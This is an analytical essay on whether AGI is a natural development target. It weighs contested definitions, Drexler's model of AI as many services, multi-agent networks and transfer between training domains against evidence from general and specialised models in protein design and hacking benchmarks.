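Another explanation is that the disagreement is about values. In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, such as art, as "essentially contested". People who fully understand these concepts still disagree about how to apply them, because calling something art is partly a way of praising it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several features of essentially contested concepts in AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, people can rank its many parts differently, and the rival groups know that others use the word differently. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all the rivals recognise a shared example. Chen and colleagues would offer human beings as the example, but LeCun would reject it because he denies that humans are general.

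The paper also tests a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only under performance-based definitions. The claim fails under definitions that require a human-like profile of abilities or efficient learning, and it can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers. The author did all the scoring alone, so the exact results deserve caution, but the general pattern matches the announcements of 2026.

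Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more worried about people who don't notice the disagreement. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* they describe an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word makes people think they share a goal when they don't. They don't regard contested concepts such as privacy and fairness as defective, and arguments over privacy help that concept keep up with new technology. They advise treating the disagreement over AGI as a sign that people want different things from AI, and discussing those differences openly. The illusion probably affects readers who see only a headline that AGI has arrived. It explains less of the disagreement among experts, since Brockman calls the concept fuzzy and Chen and colleagues say any exact threshold is arbitrary.

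Toner's account fits the disagreement best. If everyone had to define AGI before saying whether Astra qualifies, most of the argument would disappear. Agüera y Arcas could agree that Astra doesn't learn as efficiently as a child, and Hassabis could agree that it does many things nobody trained it to do. Some of the remaining disagreements would be factual, such as whether an eight-year-old can still beat Astra at something trivial, and researchers could settle those by testing.

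A smaller part of the argument looks essentially contested. Maudlin would not accept any amount of good behaviour as proof of intelligence, and better answers would not satisfy people who think an intelligent system must have its own goals. More capable models will not end those disputes, which are older than AI.

These disagreements count against one part of the natural-target view, the claim that the different definitions roughly describe the same thing, though they don't show that AGI is unreal. How strongly they count depends on how much time passes between systems meeting the first definition and the last. The verdicts in the table span five or six years, from 2023 to Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029. If systems meet the remaining definitions by then, the arguments of 2026 will resemble the quarrel between Irving's travellers over the border. If continuous learning or some other missing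 ability takes decades longer, people will have been using one name for very different things.

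## Why might AI develop as many services instead of one general system?

AI might develop as many services because people pay for particular jobs, such as translating a contract, and no single job needs every ability. If developers kept automating one kind of work after another, the collection of services could eventually cover nearly everything people can do, even if no system in it was an AGI. The strong version of this forecast, in which different services need separate systems, has done badly because one broad language model can now provide many of them. A weaker version, in which general models work in teams and use tools, has done much better.

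### An idealised decision maker

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case that AI might develop as many services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He traces the usual picture of advanced AI to an idealised model of human decision making, in which a perfectly rational person ranks all possible outcomes on a single scale, called a utility function, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. AI theorists borrowed this model when people were the only highly intelligent systems they could study. They removed human wishes and limits but kept what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot", a single decision maker that pursues goals in the world.

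People also assume that an advanced AI will exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience, improve by modifying itself and have plans for the world. Animals have to be roughly like this, but software doesn't. A company can start a program when a customer needs it and stop it a second later. It can train the program on data from thousands of copies, then replace it with a version that a different program designed.

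Drexler's favourite example is translation. An ideal translator of books would know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives. But it would only turn one piece of text into another, and planning for next year would not help it do that. A translation program can keep improving without getting any closer to the ideal rational agent, so that ideal fails Laymon's test and we can learn little about such programs from it.

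A group of perfectly rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, as an old example from voting theory shows. Suppose three purchasing programs vote on suppliers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Although each program's preferences are consistent, the group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can describe them.

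This is a strong argument against picturing AGI as a single agent with far-reaching goals. It doesn't affect definitions such as Hassabis's, which depend on what a system can do, because a model with no aims of its own could meet them. It applies more to OpenAI's definition, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

### From automated research to comprehensive services

Drexler calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. In a review also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

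AI researchers choose a problem, define a range of possible solutions, set an objective and run a program that searches for a system to meet it. Each step is a task, so AI can gradually take it over. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler pointed to programs that already designed some neural networks better than human specialists could. Better research produces better components, which speed up research, much as engineers use machine tools to make better machine tools. Progress could become very fast this way without any program rewriting itself.

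As research gets cheaper, services cover more tasks. Drexler imagines tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers a region. Translating French would be near translating Spanish and far from steering a robot. To find the right service, a program converts a request into a list of numbers and looks for the service with the most similar list. The online retailer Alibaba already recommended products this way, using a method that could find 100 close matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds.

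Some requests will not match any existing service. A slower layer of programs then adapts an existing service or trains a new one, and if that fails, a still slower layer does new research. These layers make the collection general. Because its services include building new services, the collection can extend itself to any task that AI research can solve. Drexler describes this general capacity as "a pool of functionality" and denies that it is a thing or an agent. In the talk, he says that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

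If we count the collection of services as one system, it would satisfy many definitions of AGI. Drexler therefore agrees that AI can cover the full range of tasks, and disputes only that a single agent has to do them all.

He also thinks people confuse being able to learn tasks with being able to do them. AI developers can separate the two by training a system in one place and using it in another. If a driving program needs 1,000 years of experience, a fleet of 1,000 cars can collect it in one year, and no car has to learn anything by itself.

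Drexler argues that an AGI agent would add nothing of compelling value to a collection of AI services. It would need the same skills, research tools and ways of coordinating them, and combining these in one system would hide the complexity without reducing it.

### The advantages of a single system

Drexler's critics accept much of this argument. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) is sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. His main doubts are about how well services can work together.

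Many tasks are hard to divide between services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it frequently and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. If one service interpreted the ideas and another wrote the comments, the first would have to keep passing on almost all the information it had. A single writer wouldn't need to do this.

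People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Legal, medical and accounting services would all need to read carefully, reason about causes and work out what a client wants. Ngo argues that it would probably be more efficient to build these abilities into one system.

Some program would also have to decide which services to combine for an unfamiliar job, and Ngo thinks this program would need a broad understanding of the world. It would then have much of the generality that Drexler spreads across the services. Drexler could reply that the program is itself a set of smaller services, but that set would have to compete with a program trained as a single system to do the same job.

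Shah expected AI services to come first because they need less computing power, but thought a single AGI agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. In computer vision and language, programs trained end to end, from raw input to final result, had already beaten programs that engineers assembled from separately designed parts.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, gives the clearest analogy in Drexler's favour. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers did better by building a car, a crane and a gun separately. Alexander isn't sure that thinking can be divided in the same way. Someone planning a defence against nuclear attack has few past cases to learn from and must rely on common sense, which people seem to get from knowing something about thousands of subjects. Alexander also wonders whether thinking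 is possible without agency, since a good thinker has to choose what to read and whose advice to seek.

As Alexander reports, Drexler replies that a system able to reason across many fields and learn as it goes would still be a service. This protects the claim that advanced AI doesn't need goals of its own. But if such a system counts as a service, a world of AI services could consist mainly of one general system, and the forecast of many services rules out much less than it seemed to.

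Drexler also argued against the idea that a sufficiently good learning algorithm could make the separate services unnecessary by teaching one system everything. He found a general learning algorithm quite plausible, but pointed out in the 2018 talk that someone would still have to decide what to train the system to do. He asked what the reward function could possibly be for one system learning organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and concluded that training a single system on everything was not a coherent idea.

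A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word. This is the kind of objective he could not imagine, since it rewards knowing both chemistry and Greek. It is less useful for learning tennis, because writing records very little about how to move a racket.

### Specialisation under limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues offer a more general argument for specialised AI. A system with limited resources can do better at one task if it doesn't have to use any of them for others. They find the same pattern in ecology, where an animal that can live in many habitats never has the ideal traits for any one of them. In markets, firms that fall below the standard customers demand go out of business, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI models that are too expensive or inaccurate for a particular field to lose out in the same way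 to models that fit it better.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its architecture and training for that one problem, and it was far better than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that also had to fold laundry would not predict protein shapes as well as a specialist.

The market analogy holds where the cost of using a system matters. Suppose a general model costs 100 to train and 2 per thousand uses, while a specialist costs 10 to train and 1 per thousand uses. To cover 50 tasks, a company could spend 100 training the general model or 500 training 50 specialists. The specialists save 50 for every thousand uses of each task, so they recover the extra 400 in training costs after 8,000 uses of each task. This favours specialists for very common tasks and a general model for the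 many tasks that people need only occasionally.

The ecological analogy is weaker. An animal has one body, and traits that help it dig may slow its running. A developer can copy a general model as often as needed and adapt one copy to a particular job without losing the original. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for space in the model and make each other worse. How often training on several tasks helps or harms is an empirical question.

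Human careers are also a poor guide to whether AI will specialise. Drexler points out that people have to specialise because they learn slowly and there is so much to know. He thinks similar considerations apply to machines, since organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other. But a program that can study both at once doesn't have to choose between them the way a person does.

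Specialisation can also occur inside a single model. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these roles. Goldfeder and colleagues see such routing as an admission that generality has limits. It does show that dividing up work is useful, but developers still train the parts together and release them as one model. If we called each part a service, Ngo observes, we could say the same of each lobe of the human brain. Someone who holds the natural-target view can accept any amount of specialisation inside a system, as long as the system as a whole is general.

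Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning quickly becomes intractable in the worst case, so a planner for a restricted set of situations can be much more efficient. But like the no-free-lunch theorem, this is an argument against handling *every* possible environment, which a system could cover all human work without doing.

They have a better answer to Shah's point about end-to-end training. They accept AI researchers' "bitter lesson", that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built on experts' knowledge. But a program that learns everything about proteins from data, with no help from biologists, may still do better if it studies only proteins. The success of end-to-end training therefore does not by itself show that general systems will win. Ngo's argument about shared faculties is still a problem for them because, if it is right, one system might need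 less training in total than many.

### General ability in a network of agents

Specialised systems could still produce general ability by working together. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general ability may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this a "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a report on a company's finances. A coordinating agent asks another agent to search for news and company filings. An agent that specialises in reading documents extracts the revenue and profit figures, and another, which can run code, analyses the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

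Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to develop for economic reasons. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Common communication standards already make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. The network could become general gradually as agents join it, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better coordinator. Becoming general will take longer if connecting agents remains costly.

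On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in the economy, with no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if some members were human, provided that agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. This fits the idealisation view well, because observers could not identify one system in which AGI began.

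However, Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may all be copies of one base model. In the financial example, a single model could play every role if it were given the right tools, such as search for one role and code execution for another. A copy with all the tools might write the whole report. The network would then be general because the underlying model was general, so calling it a patchwork would be misleading.

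Individual models have also been improving quickly. Part of the paper's evidence that no single agent was close to AGI was that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Anthropic's Mythos has since reached 16 hours.

Researchers have to give teams and single agents the same amount of computation to find out whether teamwork itself helps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared the two on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. They gave both the same number of thinking tokens, the fragments of text a model produces as it reasons. Across three model families, single agents did as well as teams or better.

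Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that passing information along can't add anything about its source. If one agent reads ten documents and sends a summary to another, the second agent can't learn anything about the documents that the summary leaves out, while a single agent that reads all ten still has everything. The argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of what it has read, so teams can catch up when a long text confuses it. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, reports that Tran and Kiela's teams did better on a tiny budget of 100 thinking tokens, when single agents had to stop reasoning too early, but that single agents led from 500 tokens upwards.

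*PACE* finds that teams beat a single attempt by one model in 37% of 358 comparisons, about half of which come from one study. When the single model could make several attempts, teams won 24% of 360 comparisons.

Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams did 9.2% better than a single agent at browsing the web, where agents can search in parallel, but 39% to 70% worse at planning tasks in which each step restricts the next. Coordination also reduced performance overall once a single agent was already good at the task. This counts somewhat against the patchwork hypothesis, because it suggests that better models will gain less from teamwork.

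Even capable agents can fail to cooperate. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines groups of models on problems that each model could solve alone, so any loss in performance must come from coordination. For example, one agent may not share a fact that another needs, or may accept a wrong answer without checking it. Large teams are also limited by how much text a model can take in at once, which restricts how many reports a coordinator can read. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) includes this physical limit in its theory.

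These findings count against splitting one problem among similar agents, but they apply much less when the agents have access to different things. A hospital's agent may hold patient records that a drug company's agent isn't allowed to see, and the company can't get round this by using a more intelligent model. Networks of such agents could become very important, but that wouldn't show that each agent is narrow. Equally clever people in different companies also need to trade with each other.

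### The 2019 forecast after large language models

Drexler reviewed his forecast after the release of GPT-4 and thought its abstract account of AI development still fitted the facts quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code.

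He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument about complexity, because broad abilities had turned out to fit inside one system. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable than organised groups of agents with limited tasks.

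The table compares some of his 2019 expectations with what has happened since.

| Expectation in 2019 | How it looks now |
|---|---|
| AI will take over more and more of AI research | Right. Developers use language models to produce training data for other models, for example |
| Complex services will call on simpler ones | Right. Agents use search engines, run code and delegate work to other agents |
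| Developers will separate learning from use | Largely right. Models such as GPT-5 finish their training before customers use them |
| Different tasks will need different networks | Largely wrong. One model can handle text, images and code |
| Generality will be "a challenge, not a default" | Wrong for work based on language. Developers usually train a broad model first |
| General agents will offer no compelling value | Doubtful. Companies compete to build them |

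Drexler mostly predicted how people would organise AI systems, but he was mostly wrong about where the systems would get their abilities. In 2019 he expected developers to create broad abilities by combining narrow ones. They now more often start with a broad model and narrow it with extra training or just instructions. As he wrote in his review, generality makes specialisation easier.

His more recent argument depends less on AI being built as separate systems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his later essays, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured workflows without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. This could be true even if all the intelligence came from one model. A company could sell fifty AI services, each with one limited job, that all use the same general-purpose model with different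 instructions.

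## Why might a general-purpose system be the natural target?

A general-purpose system might be the natural target of AI development because one broadly trained model can reuse what it learns, spread its cost over many jobs and take a whole project into account. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. By late 2026, general models were beating specialised ones at several tasks in protein design, which specialised models had dominated, but were far behind them at others.

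People often treat three claims about general models as one: that they are useful, that they outperform specialists, and that they come to have the same range of abilities as people. A family doctor is useful without operating as well as a surgeon, so the first claim doesn't imply the second. A system could outperform specialists at thousands of tasks and still have a range of abilities quite unlike a person's. The natural-target view requires more than usefulness, and AGI, under most definitions, requires all three claims to be true.

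### What predicting language requires

Tasks share structure, so a system that learns arithmetic once can use it in physics, tax and cooking. This is the basic argument for generality, and it is close to Ngo's point about shared abilities.

Training a model to predict text rewards some knowledge of almost everything people write about. Suppose a document says that twelve chairs at £35 each cost £420. A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a number follows the pound sign. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 plausible numbers, it gives the right one a probability of 0.001. Developers usually penalise a model by −log₂(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the penalty here is about 10 bits. A model that can multiply might give 420 a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of only about 0.15 bits. Knowledge of chemistry, street plans and office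 etiquette lowers the penalty on other documents in the same way.

Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests, as Musser reports, that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase echoes computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it could be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. Nobody has proved anything like this about language. The claim is plausible for an ideal predictor, which would need a mathematician's skill to continue an unfinished proof. But real models are not ideal predictors, and they can predict text very well on average while having serious gaps, such as being bad at arithmetic. Suppose a model is predicting a 1,000-word solution to a maths problem, and its penalty for an ordinary word is 2 bits. If it fails to predict the final answer, and the penalty for that word is 10 bits instead of 0.15, its average penalty rises by only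 about half a percent.

This is one reason why developers add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic check rewards each attempt based only on whether its final answer is correct. Musser points out that language also lets a model use other programs to make up for its weaknesses. For example, it can write a request to a calculator instead of doing the arithmetic itself. This widens what the whole system can do, although some of its generality then comes from specialised tools, much as in Drexler's comprehensive AI services.

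### When a specialised model pays for itself

A developer can train a general model once and sell it to lawyers, programmers and chemists. A specialist has to earn back its development cost from one kind of work, so it must be cheaper to run, more accurate, or both. If a general model is already available, the specialist breaks even after

n = F / (c + e × L)

uses. F is the cost of building it, c is the saving in running costs per use, e is the reduction in the error rate and L is the average cost of an error.

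Suppose an insurance company is considering spending $2 million on a specialist model to read claims. The general model it rents costs 3 cents per claim and the specialist would cost 1 cent, so c, the saving per claim, is 2 cents. At that rate, the company would have to process 100 million claims to break even. But suppose the specialist also misreads only 4% of claims, compared with 5% for the general model, and each misreading costs $10 on average. That saves another 10 cents per claim and lowers the break-even point to about 16.7 million claims. A specialist is most likely to be worth building where mistakes are expensive and there is a lot of identical work.

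Rapid progress in general models shortens the time specialist models have to pay off. With a million claims a month, the company would need almost 17 months to recover its $2 million. If a new general model matches the specialist's accuracy after 12 months, the company will have recovered only $1.44 million. The remaining $560,000 will come back at $20,000 a month, which takes another 28 months. If the general model's price also falls to 1 cent a claim, the company will never recover the rest.

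This argument supports broad products, but not unlimited breadth. A developer has no commercial reason to add an ability that hardly anyone will pay for, even if every human has it.

### Jobs that mix skills

Most jobs need several skills at once, and dividing those skills among specialised systems means handing work from one system to the next. If each hand-off preserves 95% of the relevant information and the losses are independent, about 60% remains after ten hand-offs.

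Designing a protein involves a hand-off of this kind. A protein is a chain of chemical building blocks, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A designer needs a shape that does the job and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. Biologists have often used one model for the shape and another for the sequence. NVIDIA's *Designing Protein Binders Using the Generative Model Proteina-Complexa* describes a model that generates both together, which keeps the geometry and the chemistry consistent. However, Proteina-Complexa is a specialist, trained on more than a million protein structures. Hand-offs are a reason to combine steps that depend closely on each other, but a system can do that without being general-purpose.

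Some tasks need a wider mix of skills. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, asked several general models to judge from sequence alone whether various enzymes work. Three models classified the worm protein kin-32 as active because its sequence contains all the usual working parts, but an experiment in mouse cells had found no activity. The models made the opposite mistake with two plant proteins. Their answers matched a database that labels these proteins inactive, although a published experiment had found that both work, at least in a test tube.

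A biologist has to read both the sequence and the literature to get such cases right. Mungall and Joachimiak find general models promising because one model can use both, whereas a model trained only on sequences can't use the literature. They ran these tests without search tools, so the errors don't show how well a general model would do with access to the papers.

A general-purpose system is also more flexible about its input. Each specialised protein model accepts only certain kinds, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* points out that adding a new kind may require different software or more training. A chemist who knows which two atoms form a bond can tell GPT-6.2 this and ask how the rest of the molecule fits.

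### Turning a generalist into a specialist

A system that learns quickly enough could become whichever specialist its user needs. The tasks don't need to have much in common, because the same system would learn each of them.

Developers already build specialised models from general ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a protein model that began as a smaller version of the general model GPT-4o. According to a passage from OpenAI quoted on Hacker News, the company wanted to use GPT-4o's existing knowledge, and then trained the model further, mostly on protein sequences. Extra specialisation may not add much to a strong general model, though. According to notes on the website prg-sh, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%.

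However, a model may lose some of its general abilities as it specialises. A business can keep the original and retrain copies, but its customers would then be using many specialised systems derived from the same model, an outcome Drexler could accept. The argument supports a single system in everyday use only if that system can learn new skills without losing old ones, or needs no retraining.

### Does practice at mathematics improve other abilities?

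If tasks share structure, training on one should improve performance on others, an effect called transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment.

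They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and trained copies of it on mathematics alone. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives some of their scores, in percent.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
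|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies learned mathematics about equally well. The copy that imitated solutions became much worse at following instructions and somewhat worse at programming, while the other improved on every test in the table. So whether learning a narrow skill improves a model's other abilities depends on both the skill and how the model learns it.

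The amount of transfer is less clear. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average percentage gain on other tasks by the average percentage gain on mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning copy, this ratio is about 80% on other reasoning tasks, mostly because its score on the planning test rose sixfold. Without that test, the ratio is about 15%. Some of the planning gain may also come from better formatting, since a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant often fails to answer in the format a test expects.

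Even for mathematics and programming, which seem closely related, experiments conflict on whether training in one improves the other. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on either one improved the other. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics brought only a marginal gain in programming, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Transfer can also be mostly one-way. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several attempted solutions. Training on mathematical solutions made them better at picking programs, but training on programs helped only slightly with mathematics.

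The way models format their answers also explains part of this confusion. After training on code, one of the models in *Can One Domain Help Others?* gave answers in such a rigid format that the researchers' software sometimes couldn't extract them. Its score fell, but it may have been as capable as before.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers the best clue to when transfer occurs. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science, which the original training text covers well, after practising in other fields. In fields with thin coverage, they improved little unless they practised those fields directly. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models had already learned by predicting text. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* supports that interpretation, because its models became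 more careful about special cases and kept better track of earlier steps, but did not acquire new knowledge. These findings fit Agüera y Arcas's emphasis on language better than the idea that reasoning is a single skill which any hard subject will strengthen.

The same cross-domain study found that training on a mixture of fields did about as well as training on one field alone, and often better. This matters more to the commercial argument than transfer does. A developer can put many skills into one model as long as they don't make each other worse, even if none of them helps the rest. According to the study, though, balancing the fields may become harder as their number grows. The models in these studies are also fairly small by 2026 standards. Huan and colleagues' model has 14 billion adjustable numbers, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

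### Learning to hack without hacking lessons

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot provided a rare test of transfer in a very large model. It planned to let anyone download its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but did not want to release a powerful hacking tool. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that material on cyberattacks had got into the texts used midway through training and the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed this material from both and kept the general programming material.

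Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version whose hacking skills had not been cut scored 90.5% (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The unfiltered version was therefore 57.5 points ahead of K3, and the filtered one kept 48 of those points, or 83%. The obvious interpretation is that most of the improvement in hacking came from training on other things. This makes sense because breaking into a program requires reading code, guessing where it might fail and patiently trying one idea after another, and ordinary programming exercises all these skills.

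But the numbers have other possible explanations. Moonshot may have missed some of the material, because it had spread through the training unplanned. The filter also came late. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3, so it would already have read whatever the original training text contained about hacking. It then received far more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. That practice could have taught it to use knowledge it already had. This would match the 2025 experiments, but it would not show that programming alone teaches hacking.

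The 9.5-point loss may also be more serious than it looks, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Near the top of a scale, a small drop in score can mean a large proportional increase in failures.

Kimi K3's results are a reason not to expect too much transfer, because its general strength did not bring it up to the best models' level at hacking. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks, but was far behind them at hacking in an independent British test and also lagged in mathematics. NIST, the American standards agency, gave K3 a similarly low 32% on a different hacking test. A cleaner experiment would remove material on cyberattacks from every stage of training and change nothing else.

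### General models against protein specialists

The most direct comparisons between general and specialised models have been in protein science. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for five proteins involved in cancer, immune disease and other conditions. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes. A specialised model then supplied the amino-acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest.

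The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates. OpenAI replies that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter their candidates and what they count as binding. Naughton says in *How to Design Antibodies* that BindCraft, a specialised tool from 2024, can find a suitable binder for many targets within tens of attempts. A fair comparison would test shapes from GPT-6.2 and a current specialised tool using the same filters and the same laboratory.

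Since specialists wrote the sequences and chose the candidates, this experiment shows only that GPT-6.2 can do one step of the work. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shapes of existing minibinders, but not their sequences, and wrote new sequences itself. For three known minibinder targets, 109 of 189 designs bound (58%), compared with 14 of 107 (13%) for three unpublished shapes.

That drop could mean the model was partly remembering published proteins, a doubt some scientists raise in UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. But the success rate for one of the known targets was also only 14%, so the unpublished shapes may just have been difficult. Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports that 38 of the 123 successful designs shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original, which would not happen if the model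 were purely copying.

Mungall and Joachimiak found stronger evidence that general models can read a protein sequence. They took working enzymes and changed one amino acid, either at the place where the enzyme does its chemistry or at a place with no known function. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 judged only 3 of 58 enzymes with the first kind of change to be active, and all 58 with the second kind. A model that merely recognised the protein would have given the same answer both times. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did almost that when run with little reasoning, judging 45 and 50 of the 58 active. (Mungall and Joachimiak did not make the changed enzymes in a laboratory, so they were measuring whether the models noticed the right position.)

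OpenAI also compared its models with specialists in computer tests. The table combines figures from Infobae and from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The "internal model" is a more capable model that OpenAI has not released.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (internal model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
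| Work out how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a complete shape from a sequence (0 to 1) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models win the first three, though not always against the newest specialist models. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and specialists have improved since. The general models lose the last by a wide margin, but their score has risen from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the internal model, according to Head Topics. If each new model added another 0.12, catching up would take about five more models, but progress may not be that steady.

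General models also do worse than the best specialised ones at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Mungall and Joachimiak describe PG-LLM, a benchmark in which thirteen general models ranked protein variants in 276 tasks. The best of them beat most specialised predictors that use only the protein's sequence, but not the leading specialist. Specialists are still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) raised the best score on ProteinGym, the source of most of those tasks, from 0.518 to 0.556.

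Specialised models do worse when a request is less standard. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested how well models design proteins from written instructions. Two specialised language models met the hard constraints in 60% to 95% of requests, but in two of the three kinds of task, both scored zero on whether their designs fitted the stated rationale. The general models' scores fell more gradually as the criteria became more demanding.

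Predicting a protein's shape suits a specialist system because the question always has the same form, researchers have a huge collection of known answers, and very little of that information exists as prose. Weather forecasting is similar, since its records consist of decades of measurements. Driving and robotics also depend on information that people rarely write down, so training on internet text should give a general-purpose system less of an advantage there. According to Kasanmascheff's news report *OpenAI*, Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist in Zurich, thinks specialised models will stay ahead at most individual tasks. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life-science research, told Nature that key stages of the work still need specialised models.

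### Breadth without a human outline

Protein design leaves little doubt that general models are useful. A researcher can switch GPT-6.2 from one task to another by changing the instructions, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Whether general models do better than specialised ones depends on the task, and this is changing quickly. Even where general models do better, people may keep using cheaper specialised ones, just as they still use pocket calculators.

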